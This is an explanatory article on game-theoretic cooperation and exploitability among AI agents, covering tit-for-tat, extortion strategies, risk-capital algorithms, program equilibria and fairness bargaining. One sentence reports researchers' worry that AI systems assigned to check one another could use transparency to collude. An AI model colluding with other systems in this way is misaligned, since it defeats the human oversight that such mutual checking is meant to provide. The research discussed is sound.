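# The tradeoff between cooperation and exploitability in multi-agent AI

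## Why cooperating exposes an agent to exploitation

An agent that cooperates readily does well with partners who also cooperate, but badly with partners who take the benefit and return nothing. An agent built never to lose avoids that damage, but two such agents often end up with less than they could both have had by cooperating. Game theorists have studied this tradeoff since the 1950s. AI researchers began studying it seriously around 2020, because they expected software agents to negotiate, trade and share resources for people whose interests only partly overlap.

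### A single meeting

The standard model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), it originated in a 1950 experiment by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, in which two colleagues played the game a hundred times in a row. In the version below, each cell gives the agent's payoff first and the other player's second.

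| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates** | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 |
| **The agent defects** | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

Defection is the action that gives an agent a higher payoff in a single round, whatever the other player does, at the other player's expense. Here it raises the agent's payoff by 1/4 in both columns. Cooperating therefore means giving up 1/4 so that the other player gets an extra 3/4.

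A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only one in this game is mutual defection. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no change could make one player better off without making the other worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because mutual cooperation would give each player 1/2 more.

An agent's guaranteed value is the highest average payoff it can secure whatever the other agent does. In this game it is 1/4, which the agent secures by defecting. "Exploitation" can mean two things. Exploitation below the guaranteed value means getting less than that value, as a cooperator does against a defector. Exploitation below a fair share means getting more than the guaranteed value but less of the joint gain than some stated standard of fairness would give. In a symmetric game like this one, the obvious standard is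 an equal split, 3/4 each.

Suppose the agent cooperates with probability *p*. Against a defector, its expected payoff is (1 − *p*)/4, which is *p*/4 less than the 1/4 it can guarantee by defecting. Any positive *p* therefore exposes it to a loss, and even a 10% chance of cooperating lowers its expected payoff by 0.025. Setting *p* to zero removes this risk, but two agents who both do so get 1/4 each instead of the 3/4 they would get by cooperating, so each gives up 1/2 to avoid a possible loss of 1/4.

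### Repeated play

In a single meeting, the agent's move can't affect the other player's. Repeated meetings change this because each player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. But repetition encourages cooperation only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they do, both have reason to defect in that round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first.

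When a game has no known last round, the folk theorem applies. If the players care enough about future rounds, an equilibrium can produce any average payoffs that the game allows, provided each player gets more than its guaranteed value. Both players follow some pattern of play, and whoever departs from it faces defection from then on and drops to 1/4. Permanent cooperation is one such pattern, but so are many lopsided ones in which one player gets barely more than 1/4. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium. The theorem shows that selfish players can sustain cooperation, but it doesn't predict whether they will reach it.

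In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod looked for strategies that achieve mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He invited people to submit programs and had each one play every other, a copy of itself and a player that moved at random. The winner was tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won again in a second tournament of 63 programs, whose entrants had all seen the results of the first. Tit-for-tat is the simplest form of reciprocity, which means cooperating with agents that cooperate and withdrawing cooperation from those that do not.

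Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and 1/4 in every later one, so over a hundred rounds it averages 0.2475 instead of the 0.25 it could guarantee by always defecting. Against any opponent, the rounds in which tit-for-tat cooperates and the opponent defects outnumber the rounds in which the reverse happens by at most one, so its total never falls more than 1/4 below the guaranteed total. Tit-for-tat risks this loss because it cooperates before it knows how its opponent will play, and provably no design can be both fully safe and fully cooperative. In return, tit-for-tat gives a self-interested partner good reason to cooperate. With the payoffs above, cooperating throughout beats defecting throughout if the chance of another round exceeds one in three.

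The tournament victories may not generalise far. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code to run and replayed the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. A similar but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, with rules for escaping deadlocks and for giving up on hostile opponents, won another 31%. But the programs in that tournament cooperated 75% of the time, partly because many entrants had designed theirs to cooperate with tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues ran 272 strategies together, no program from the second tournament finished above sixteenth, and most of the top places went to machine-trained strategies that cooperate with one another and appear to exploit weaker ones.

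### Mistakes and forgiveness

Accidental defections are a worse problem for tit-for-tat than the lost first round. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. In the next round the victim copies the defection, while the culprit copies the victim's earlier cooperation. They keep swapping roles, so each player alternates between payoffs of 1 and 0, an average of 1/2 instead of 3/4, until another mistake breaks the pattern. That second mistake may just as well lead to mutual defection as restore cooperation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the long-run average is 1/2 for any error rate above zero and below one half, the same as if both players tossed coins.

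The usual fix is for the agent to forgive some defections, responding to each with cooperation with probability *g*. After an accidental defection between two such agents, each round has probability *g* of restoring mutual cooperation. But this leniency also benefits a constant defector, which now averages 1/4 + 3*g*/4, while the forgiving agent averages (1 − *g*)/4. The table gives results for several values of *g*. The second column assumes that each intended move flips with probability 1%, and the columns on the defector assume no errors.

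| Chance of forgiving (*g*) | Average with a copy of itself | Average against a constant defector | The defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tit-for-tat) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 0.708 | 0.225 | 0.325 |
| 1/3 | 0.736 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 2/3 | 0.743 | 0.083 | 0.750 |
| 1 (always cooperates) | 0.745 | 0 | 1 |

Raising forgiveness (*g*) from 0 to 0.1 recovers most of the payoff lost to errors, but lowers the agent's payoff against a defector by 0.025 per round. Raising it from 1/3 to 2/3 adds 0.007 to the agent's payoff with a copy of itself and lowers its payoff against a defector by 0.083. At *g* = 2/3, the defector earns 3/4, as much as it would by cooperating, so the prospect of retaliation no longer deters defection. This limit depends on the payoffs. The general formula, which Molander derived in 1985, gives 2/3 here and 1/3 with the payoffs Axelrod used (5, 3, 1 and 0).

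Deterrence also assumes that the opponent responds to incentives. Against an opponent that always defects, the forgiving agent loses *g*/4 every round. At *g* = 0.1, it loses 25 points over a thousand rounds, while strict tit-for-tat loses 1/4 of a point in total.

Tournaments with errors do not necessarily favor the most forgiving strategies. When Knight and colleagues added a 1% error rate to the field from Axelrod's second tournament, tit-for-tat fell out of the top ten, as expected. But the new winner cooperated in 61% of its moves, less than the field's average of 65%. Forgiveness helps among players who reciprocate, but in a mixed field a strategy can also gain by cooperating slightly less than the others. Knight and colleagues concede that the comparison is a bit unfair to the old programs, whose designers might well have built in error correction had they known about the noise.

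The underlying difficulty is that an agent can see a defection but not whether it was an accident. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, looked for deterministic strategies that can cope with both accidental and deliberate defections. Such a strategy must restore full cooperation with a copy of itself when errors are rare, and must never earn less than its opponent in the long run. (With the payoffs used here, the second property also keeps an agent at or above its guaranteed value, because the two players' payoffs always add up to at least 1/2.) No strategy that remembers only the last round qualifies. Eight of the 65,536 strategies that remember two rounds do. With three rounds of memory, about seven trillion strategies qualify, which is still a minute fraction of the total.

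Under one of these, which Murase and Baek call CAPRI, the victim of an accidental defection defects exactly once, the culprit cooperates through the punishment, and both then go back to cooperating. Players can also escape mutual defection if one of them happens to cooperate. In any situation its rules don't cover, CAPRI defects. Longer memory therefore softens the tradeoff, but the recovery depends on the culprit following the same rules. The guarantee of full cooperation applies to a pair of CAPRI players, and a well-meaning partner that plays differently may create a situation the rules don't cover, in which case CAPRI defects against it.

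### Extortion

An agent can be completely safe from exploitation below its guaranteed value, the only kind discussed so far, and still do badly. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of strategies, now called zero-determinant strategies, that let one player enforce a linear relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Each strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The opponent cannot escape the relation by remembering more rounds.

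Some members of the family are extortionate. With an extortion factor of 3, the extorter's average payoff exceeds 1/4 by three times as much as the other player's does. For the payoffs used here, one such strategy cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.5 after cooperating alone, 0.3 after defecting alone, and 0 after mutual defection. A victim who always defects averages 1/4. If the victim always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in 60% of rounds, so the victim averages 0.45 and the extorter 0.85.

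The victim's best reply is to cooperate fully. An agent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to raise its own payoff will therefore tend to end up cooperating fully, earning well above its guaranteed value but far below an equal share. Press and Dyson simulated ten such learners, using Axelrod's payoffs and an extortion factor of 5, and all ten reached the point where the extorter earned its maximum. They had no proof that this must always happen, but found no exception in a much larger number of trials. The outcome is Pareto-optimal, meaning the victim could not earn more without the extorter earning less, so a test that looks only for wasted payoff would not detect the exploitation.

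A victim that plays tit-for-tat refuses extortion automatically. Tit-for-tat forces equal long-run payoffs while the extorter forces unequal ones, and the only outcome that satisfies both is mutual defection, where each gets 1/4. Refusal lowers the victim's payoff by 0.2 per round and the extorter's by 0.6, so it makes sense if the extorter will notice and relent. If the extorter has fixed its strategy and no longer responds to what the victim does, refusal achieves nothing. Press and Dyson liken the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or spoil the deal for both. Reciprocity by itself does not solve the bargaining problem of how to divide a gain that both sides want.

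Extortion works less well among many agents. Two extorters who meet hold each other to 1/4, and *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that such strategies do not last in an evolving population. When Knight and colleagues added a collection of zero-determinant and other strategies to the field from Axelrod's second tournament, a generous member of Press and Dyson's family that cooperates in most rounds came first. An extorter is mainly dangerous in a long two-party relationship where it has committed to its strategy and the other party learns.

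### How AI research took up the problem

That combination of learning and commitment is one reason the subject interests AI researchers. Clifton (2020) wrote *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent conflict between advanced AI systems. Clifton treats many failures of cooperation as mutual defection and separates two motives for it: greed, the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator, and fear, the loss from cooperating with a defector. (Both equal 1/4 in the game above.) Clifton suggests that these problems might be different for machines, because they may be able to make binding commitments, modify themselves and model one another in ways that people cannot.

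Later that year Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, proposed "Cooperative AI" as a field. Work on multi-agent systems had concentrated on settings where all agents share a goal, and they wanted more research on settings with mixed motives, where trust, deception and commitment matter. They also warned that some of the skills that help an agent cooperate are close to those that help it coerce others. The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. The foundation made an early grant of $500,000 to Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University for work on the game-theoretic foundations of cooperative AI.

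Some of the early technical work built directly on Axelrod's. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) proposed a graded tit-for-tat for learning agents, in which an agent estimates how cooperative its partners are and roughly matches them. This suits settings where full cooperation isn't possible but partial cooperation is still better than none.

Developers could build friendly AI agents, but they have clear financial incentives to sell ones that are strategic and hard to exploit, according to *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe that even agents that faithfully serve their users will come into conflict if those users' interests diverge. They call for designs that neither coerce others nor give in to coercion. They are sceptical of remedies that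 require all agents to run the same learning algorithm, since rival companies will build the agents separately and each agent will meet others it knows little about.

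## Cooperating with a stranger who may defect

Tit-for-tat risks 1/4 on every new partner, because it cooperates before it has seen how the partner plays. An agent that meets many strangers may want to risk less. It can start with very small risks and raise them as the partner responds, or it can inspect the partner's program before acting.

### Gradual risk

*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a gradual approach to cooperation that starts from a limit on losses. A strategy is ε-safe if its expected payoff is at most ε below the guaranteed value, whatever the opponent does. In a repeated game, ε limits the total loss over all rounds, so tit-for-tat is 1/4-safe. Risk capital is the amount an agent is willing to lose. It starts at ε, shrinks when the agent takes a risk that doesn't pay off, and grows when the agent earns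 more than its guaranteed value.

A perfectly safe agent (ε = 0) must defect until its partner has cooperated, so two such agents never cooperate with each other. Any chance of cooperating before then, even in the first round, lowers the agent's expected payoff against a constant defector. It can never recover this loss, because no strategy earns more than 1/4 against a defector.

A small positive ε is enough to break the deadlock, because cooperation can return more than it risks. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1/4, while a partner's cooperation raises it by 3/4. Consider an illustration that is not from Roman and colleagues, with the payoffs used so far, a total risk of 0.01, and a partner that cooperates with the probability the agent used one round earlier. The agent stakes all its capital every round.

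| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capital at the start** | 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.27 |
| **Agent's chance of cooperating** | 0.04 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| **Partner's chance of cooperating** | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |

A capital of 0.01 lets the agent cooperate with probability 0.04, since 0.04 × 1/4 = 0.01. In round 2 the agent has no capital left and defects, but the partner cooperates with probability 0.04, which adds 0.03 to the agent's capital. The capital triples every two rounds in this way. Cooperating in round 7 uses up most of the capital, so the agent's probability of cooperating falls to 0.08 in round 8. The partner copies that drop in round 9, and from round 10 both cooperate fully.

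Against a constant defector, this agent loses 0.01 in the first round and never cooperates again. With the responsive partner, it finishes 3.2 points behind an agent that cooperated fully from the start, whether the game lasts twenty rounds or a thousand. Cutting the initial risk a hundredfold, to 0.0001, delays the first round in which the agent is certain to cooperate only from round 7 to round 17.

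Roman and colleagues derive a general formula for the delay before full cooperation (Proposition 5). The delay is about log(1/ε) / log(Φ) rounds, where Φ = (1 + √(1 + 4*C*))/2 and *C* is the return from the partner's cooperation divided by the loss from cooperating with a defector. In the example, *C* is 3 and Φ is about 2.3, so ε = 0.01 gives a delay of six rounds. The example's actual delay is slightly longer because the formula leaves out the payoff the agent gives up by cooperating along the way. The delay depends on ε but not on the length of the game, so in a long game the payoff lost to the delay is a negligible share of the total.

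This result assumes that the partner responds to the agent's probability of cooperating, which real partners usually can't see. Suppose the partner in the example copied the agent's actual moves instead. The agent has a 96% chance of defecting in round 1, and it uses up the 0.01 whether or not it defects, because the limit applies to expected losses. If it defects, the partner sees only the defection, and neither side ever cooperates. A partner that opens with cooperation, as tit-for-tat does, avoids the problem by giving the agent 3/4 immediately. Taking very small risks therefore works well with partners who cooperate first or can see intentions, but much less well between two equally cautious agents.

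### The ARCTIC algorithm

Roman and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, ARCTIC, named after the title of their paper. It begins with zero capital and repeats three steps each round:

1. It predicts the opponent's behaviour by mixing two models. One is an adversary that minimises the agent's payoff, with weight 1 − ε. The other is a partner that rewards cooperation above some threshold and punishes anything less, with weight ε.
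2. It plays the best response to that mixture.
3. It adds to ε the difference between its expected payoff in that round and its guaranteed value, up to a maximum of 1.

They trained neural networks to play this way and compared them with an ordinary learning agent and a "cooperation-promoting" agent, which uses only the second model. The table gives average totals over 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The guaranteed value is 25, and full mutual cooperation gives each player 75.

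| Agent | Against a defector | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Cooperation-promoting | 9.9 | 55.2 |
| ARCTIC, no starting capital | 24.8 | 34.1 |
| ARCTIC, starting capital of 1 | 24.6 | 45.4 |

ARCTIC's protection against defectors works. It loses 0.2 points against a defector, compared with 15 for the cooperation-promoting agent. Starting capital also seems worthwhile, since it adds 11 points when ARCTIC plays a copy of itself and loses only another 0.2 against a defector. With it, ARCTIC still gets well under half of the 50 points that cooperation could add. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the threshold, which Roman and colleagues set at 50% cooperation in these runs. Even two cooperation-promoting agents fall 20 points short of the maximum.

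Caution has a bigger downside in the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator and the only danger is a partner who defects. Two ordinary learners score 99.5 out of 100 each, while two ARCTIC agents score 27.0 without starting capital and 73.4 with it. But against a defector, the ordinary learner scores 0.1, while ARCTIC scores about 25 with or without starting capital.

Roman and colleagues state that the method does not ensure the agent a fair share. An ARCTIC agent will keep cooperating with a partner that takes most of the gain, as long as the agent gets more than its guaranteed value. It would treat the extorter described earlier, which left its victim with 0.45 per round and took 0.85, as a good investment returning 0.2 per round.

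### Reading the other agent's program

Agents can increase their risk gradually only if they interact over many rounds. In a single meeting, an agent can instead make a conditional commitment, a binding policy whose action depends on what the other agent has verifiably committed to. This is easier to imagine with software agents, because one may be able to read another's code.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), a research agenda for the game theory of advanced AI agents, gives the example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, but each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean their streets, each fund gets 30,000 units of value. If both give to climate charities, each gets 40,000. If only one gives to climate charities, that fund gets only 20,000, so this is a Prisoner's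 Dilemma. Now suppose AI systems run the two funds, and each can read the other's code before deciding where the money goes.

In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and then chooses the player's action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's cooperative solution, which others had found in the 1980s, is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3/4. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1/4.

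This program is perfectly safe and still cooperates, even though the players meet only once. The earlier argument against perfect safety doesn't apply, because it depends on the agent having to act before it knows anything about its partner.

The weakness of this rule is that the two programs must be identical. Adding a comment to one copy is enough to make them defect on each other, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. Players who can talk beforehand might agree on the exact text, but if two charities built their systems separately, with code specific to their own causes, their programs would almost certainly not match.

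### Proving that the other agent will cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of text with a search for proofs. The paper's program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

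Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, though this is much less obvious, since each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. The explanation uses Löb's theorem, which states that if a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. Let *P* be "both FairBots cooperate". By FairBot's definition, a proof of *P* would make both of them cooperate, so the system can prove that if *P* is provable, *P* is true. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove *P*. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if they are written in different languages. The result also holds for programs that give up after searching proofs of a fixed length, provided the limit is high enough.

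FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, although it could safely defect against them. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a flaw and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators, which get nothing in a population of PrudentBots.

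To avoid being exploited, a proof-based program must defect whenever it fails to find a proof that the other agent will cooperate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. A proof-based agent would then defect even against a neural network that would have cooperated.

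### Simulating the other agent

Simulating a program is often easier than proving things about it. The obvious design simulates the other program and copies what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and copies the result. (This ε is a probability, whereas the ε in "ε-safe" is a payoff.) When two copies of this program meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates unconditionally. Each earlier program in the chain copies that move, so both copies cooperate.

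The design works like tit-for-tat within a single meeting, with the unconditional cooperation taking the place of the first round. It shares tit-for-tat's weakness and loses ε/4 on average against a constant defector. Making ε smaller reduces the loss but lengthens the chain of simulations, which averages 1/ε program runs, so the loss multiplied by the average number of runs is always 1/4. At ε = 1%, the value Conitzer and Oesterheld use, the loss is 0.0025 and the chain averages 100 runs. At 0.1%, the loss is 0.00025 and the average is 1,000 runs. Setting ε to zero would make the program perfectly safe, but two copies playing each other would never finish running.

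There is an upper limit too. As with forgiveness in tit-for-tat, defecting on the program would pay if ε were above 2/3.

The extra computation may be avoidable. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld agreed that the back-and-forth is wasteful when ε is very low. He suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and work out the result without running the whole chain. That would bring back some of the need to analyse the other program, though only for patterns the compiler knows.

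Designers also don't need to agree on one approach. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the simulation-based program and FairBot cooperate with each other. PrudentBot cooperates with the simulation-based program only if it tolerates a little unconditional cooperation. A strict version requires proof that its partner *always* defects against a defector, and the simulation-based program fails this test because it cooperates unconditionally with probability ε. So a small chance of being exploited, which barely lowers a program's payoff against defectors, can lose it the whole gain from cooperating with a strict partner.

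Simulation is harder with three or more players. If each program simulates two others, simulations multiply faster than the ε rule can end them. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that every branch stops at the same depth. They also prove that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs cannot reach all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's approach allows.

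### Whether agents can read and verify each other

All of these designs assume that each agent can see the program that will actually decide. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call full transparency a strong assumption. An agent may be able to query a deployed model without seeing its weights, or may know only which company made it. They model this by giving each program a probability distribution over what its opponent might be. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency raised both how much cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and how much emerged as successful programs spread through a population. Partial transparency therefore still helps, though less than full transparency. They also worry that AI systems assigned to check one another could use the same transparency to collude.

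Access to code is useful only if the agent understands it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% with every identifier scrambled. Models did worse on strategies that use randomness, as Oesterheld's design does. Current models would probably do better, but even small error rates matter here. If an agent mistook 12% of defectors for cooperators, it would lose an average of 0.03 per meeting with a defector, three times what the gradual agent above risks in a whole game.

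Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's strategies were also short programs written by people. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, which nobody can read in the same way. The model could instead write a short program and let that program play for it, but the partner would need to know that the program it read is the one that will run. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists obstacles to this kind of commitment, including code that someone can change after inspection and code that others can't fully inspect.

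*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a way to enforce an agreement by checking an agent's actions instead of reading the agent itself. The parties write their agreement as formal rules, such as which hotels an assistant may book and for how many nights. The agent can act only through a gatekeeping program, which blocks any action that doesn't come with a valid proof that it satisfies the rules. Finding a proof can be hard, but the agent does that, and the gatekeeper only has to check it. This works even if someone has hijacked the agent, so neither party has to trust the other's AI. They do have to trust the gatekeeper, and they must be able to specify in advance what counts as cooperation, which is easy for a hotel booking but much harder for an open-ended partnership.

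Even with better verification, agents might not find a cooperative equilibrium. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the theory describes which programs a rational designer would submit, but not how an agent could learn to cooperate this way on its own. In experiments with program games, standard learning algorithms have converged on mutual defection.

Verification also does not determine how agents share the gain. Tennenholtz proved a version of the folk theorem for program equilibria, so these equilibria can be lopsided, as they can in repeated games. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the example of an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time, which is the same split the extorter gets. The first player accepts this because the other's program will defect against any program that would give the first player more.

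## Bargaining when agents disagree about what is fair

Two agents may both want to cooperate but disagree about how. They then face a bargaining problem, a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the agents rank differently. Withdrawing cooperation from defectors protects an agent from exploitation, but it doesn't help settle this disagreement.

### Two reasonable standards

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which two agents each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. They get nothing unless they choose the same one.

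| | Agent 2 chooses Bach | Agent 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither agent is tempted to defect here, because nobody gains from a mismatch. They only need to agree on a concert, which requires a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes for all agents together. Bach has the higher sum of payoffs, 5 to 4, but Stravinsky has the higher payoff for the worse-off agent, 2 to 1. The product of payoffs is 4 for either concert but 4.5 for a coin toss between them, which gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5. All three rules are impartial, in that swapping the agents' labels leaves the scores unchanged, so two developers could choose different ones in good faith.

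The agents' guaranteed values don't settle the matter. By randomising, agent 1 can guarantee itself 4/3 and agent 2 can guarantee itself 2/3. Both concerts give each agent more than that, so an agent that protects only its guaranteed value, as ARCTIC does, would accept either one.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them, as might happen if two companies built negotiating systems without consulting each other. Some of the agents used LOLA, an early opponent-shaping method that accounts for how an agent's actions change what its opponent learns. Others used amTFT(*w*), a version of tit-for-tat for learned behaviour. It trains one policy that maximises a chosen welfare function *w* and another that punishes the partner, and switches to the second when the partner departs from the first.

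In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, separately trained LOLA agents cooperated with each other. In the repeated concert game, different training runs settled on different concerts, and agents from those runs often failed to coordinate. For both methods, scores in the bargaining games fell slightly when the paired agents shared a welfare function and sharply when they didn't.

Punishing a partner for following a different standard of fairness can add to the damage. In a second game, the agents collect coins on a grid, and maximising the total payoff benefits one agent more than the other. A welfare function that also values equality lets the disadvantaged agent take some extra coins. Stastny and colleagues found that amTFT(*w*) agents sometimes mistook a partner's different but impartial standard for defection and retaliated.

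### The cost of being flexible

Their remedy, amTFT(*W*), replaces the single welfare function with a set *W* of acceptable ones. It works as follows:

1. The agent picks a welfare function from *W*, at random or by preference, and plays accordingly.
2. If the partner seems to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws again from *W*.
3. If the partner is defecting, the agent punishes it, as before.

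Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of welfare functions to use as standards of fairness: the sum of payoffs, a function that penalises inequality, or both. Each agent checked for disagreement before it punished its partner, so an honest difference over fairness didn't lead to retaliation. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no welfare function in common, so one flexible agent could prevent failure if its set included its partner's standard.

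But a flexible agent ends up with whatever an inflexible one insists on. If agent 1 accepts both standards and agent 2 accepts only the one that favours equality, agent 1 keeps drawing until it reaches agent 2's standard, and they go to Stravinsky. The table shows the incentives, assuming two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert.

| | Agent 2 is flexible | Agent 2 insists on Stravinsky |
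|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Agent 1 insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each agent gains by insisting if the other yields, and both get nothing if neither does. With these payoffs, an agent does better by insisting if it thinks the other is less than one-third likely to insist. Two agents that each expect the other to be reasonable and yield will therefore both insist. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each insists a third of the time, so both get nothing in one meeting out of nine.

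Binding commitments can make such clashes more likely. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, describes two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. Each could instead promise to back down if the demands are incompatible. But if the other AI sees this promise, it can safely demand more, which is a reason not to make the promise.

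### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

An agent can resist exploitation without refusing every deal it considers unfair. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes that an agent accept an unfair deal only if the other side also gets less than it would have got from what the agent considers a fair one. In Yudkowsky's example, two agents get 12 each from a fair deal and 8 each if bargaining fails. An agent should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and the other side 14, since others would learn to offer it nothing better. It can accept a deal that gives it 10 and the other side 11, because the other side would have got 12 from the fair deal and so gains nothing by claiming a different idea of fairness.

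When one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the agent can get the same effect by refusing unfair offers with some probability, a rule that *Probabilistic Negotiation* credits to Yudkowsky. Suppose the two are splitting 10 and the agent thinks 5–5 is fair. If the proposer asks for 6 and the agent accepts with probability 0.8, the proposer expects 4.8, less than the 5 it would get by offering an even split. The agent doesn't have to work out whether the proposer is greedy or sincerely thinks 6–4 is fair, because the proposer expects less than 5 in both cases.

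The price is that one in five of these offers ends with both sides getting nothing. The agent's own expected payoff falls from 4 to 3.2, and the expected total from 10 to 8. Any acceptance probability below 5/6 would deter a 6–4 offer, so the agent must refuse at least 17% of the time, the figure that also appears in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*. More lopsided offers require more refusals:

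| Offer (proposer–agent) | Minimum share of offers refused | Agent's expected payoff at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6–4 | 17% | 3.33 |
| 7–3 | 29% | 2.14 |
| 8–2 | 38% | 1.25 |
| 9–1 | 44% | 0.56 |

In the concert game, if agent 2 thinks Stravinsky is fair, it would have to refuse Bach at least half the time to keep agent 1's expected payoff from exceeding 2. These refusals would destroy half the value of going to Bach, even if agent 1 sincerely believes in maximising the total.

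Yudkowsky notes that an agent using this rule must also take the proposer's alternatives into account. A 20% refusal rate won't deter a proposer that can take a refused 6–4 offer to someone else without losing anything, because it will soon get its 6. Yudkowsky assumes that the agent already has a standard of fairness and asks only how to defend it, so the rule doesn't determine which split is fair.

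In the comments on the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each agent gets what the *other* agent considers its fair share. If one agent thinks 12–12 is fair and the other thinks 11–13 is, they get 11 and 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But an agent's claim about fairness then affects only the other's payoff, so it loses nothing by exaggerating. Another commenter objected that a spiteful agent could exaggerate freely, and others objected that an agent could blackmail the other by threatening to exaggerate. Yudkowsky's rule lowers the payoff of an agent that exaggerates, which is worth some waste if such agents are common.

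### Making failed bargaining less costly

Agents can also reduce the damage from failed bargaining without changing their demands. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves some or all of them better off and none worse off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2021.

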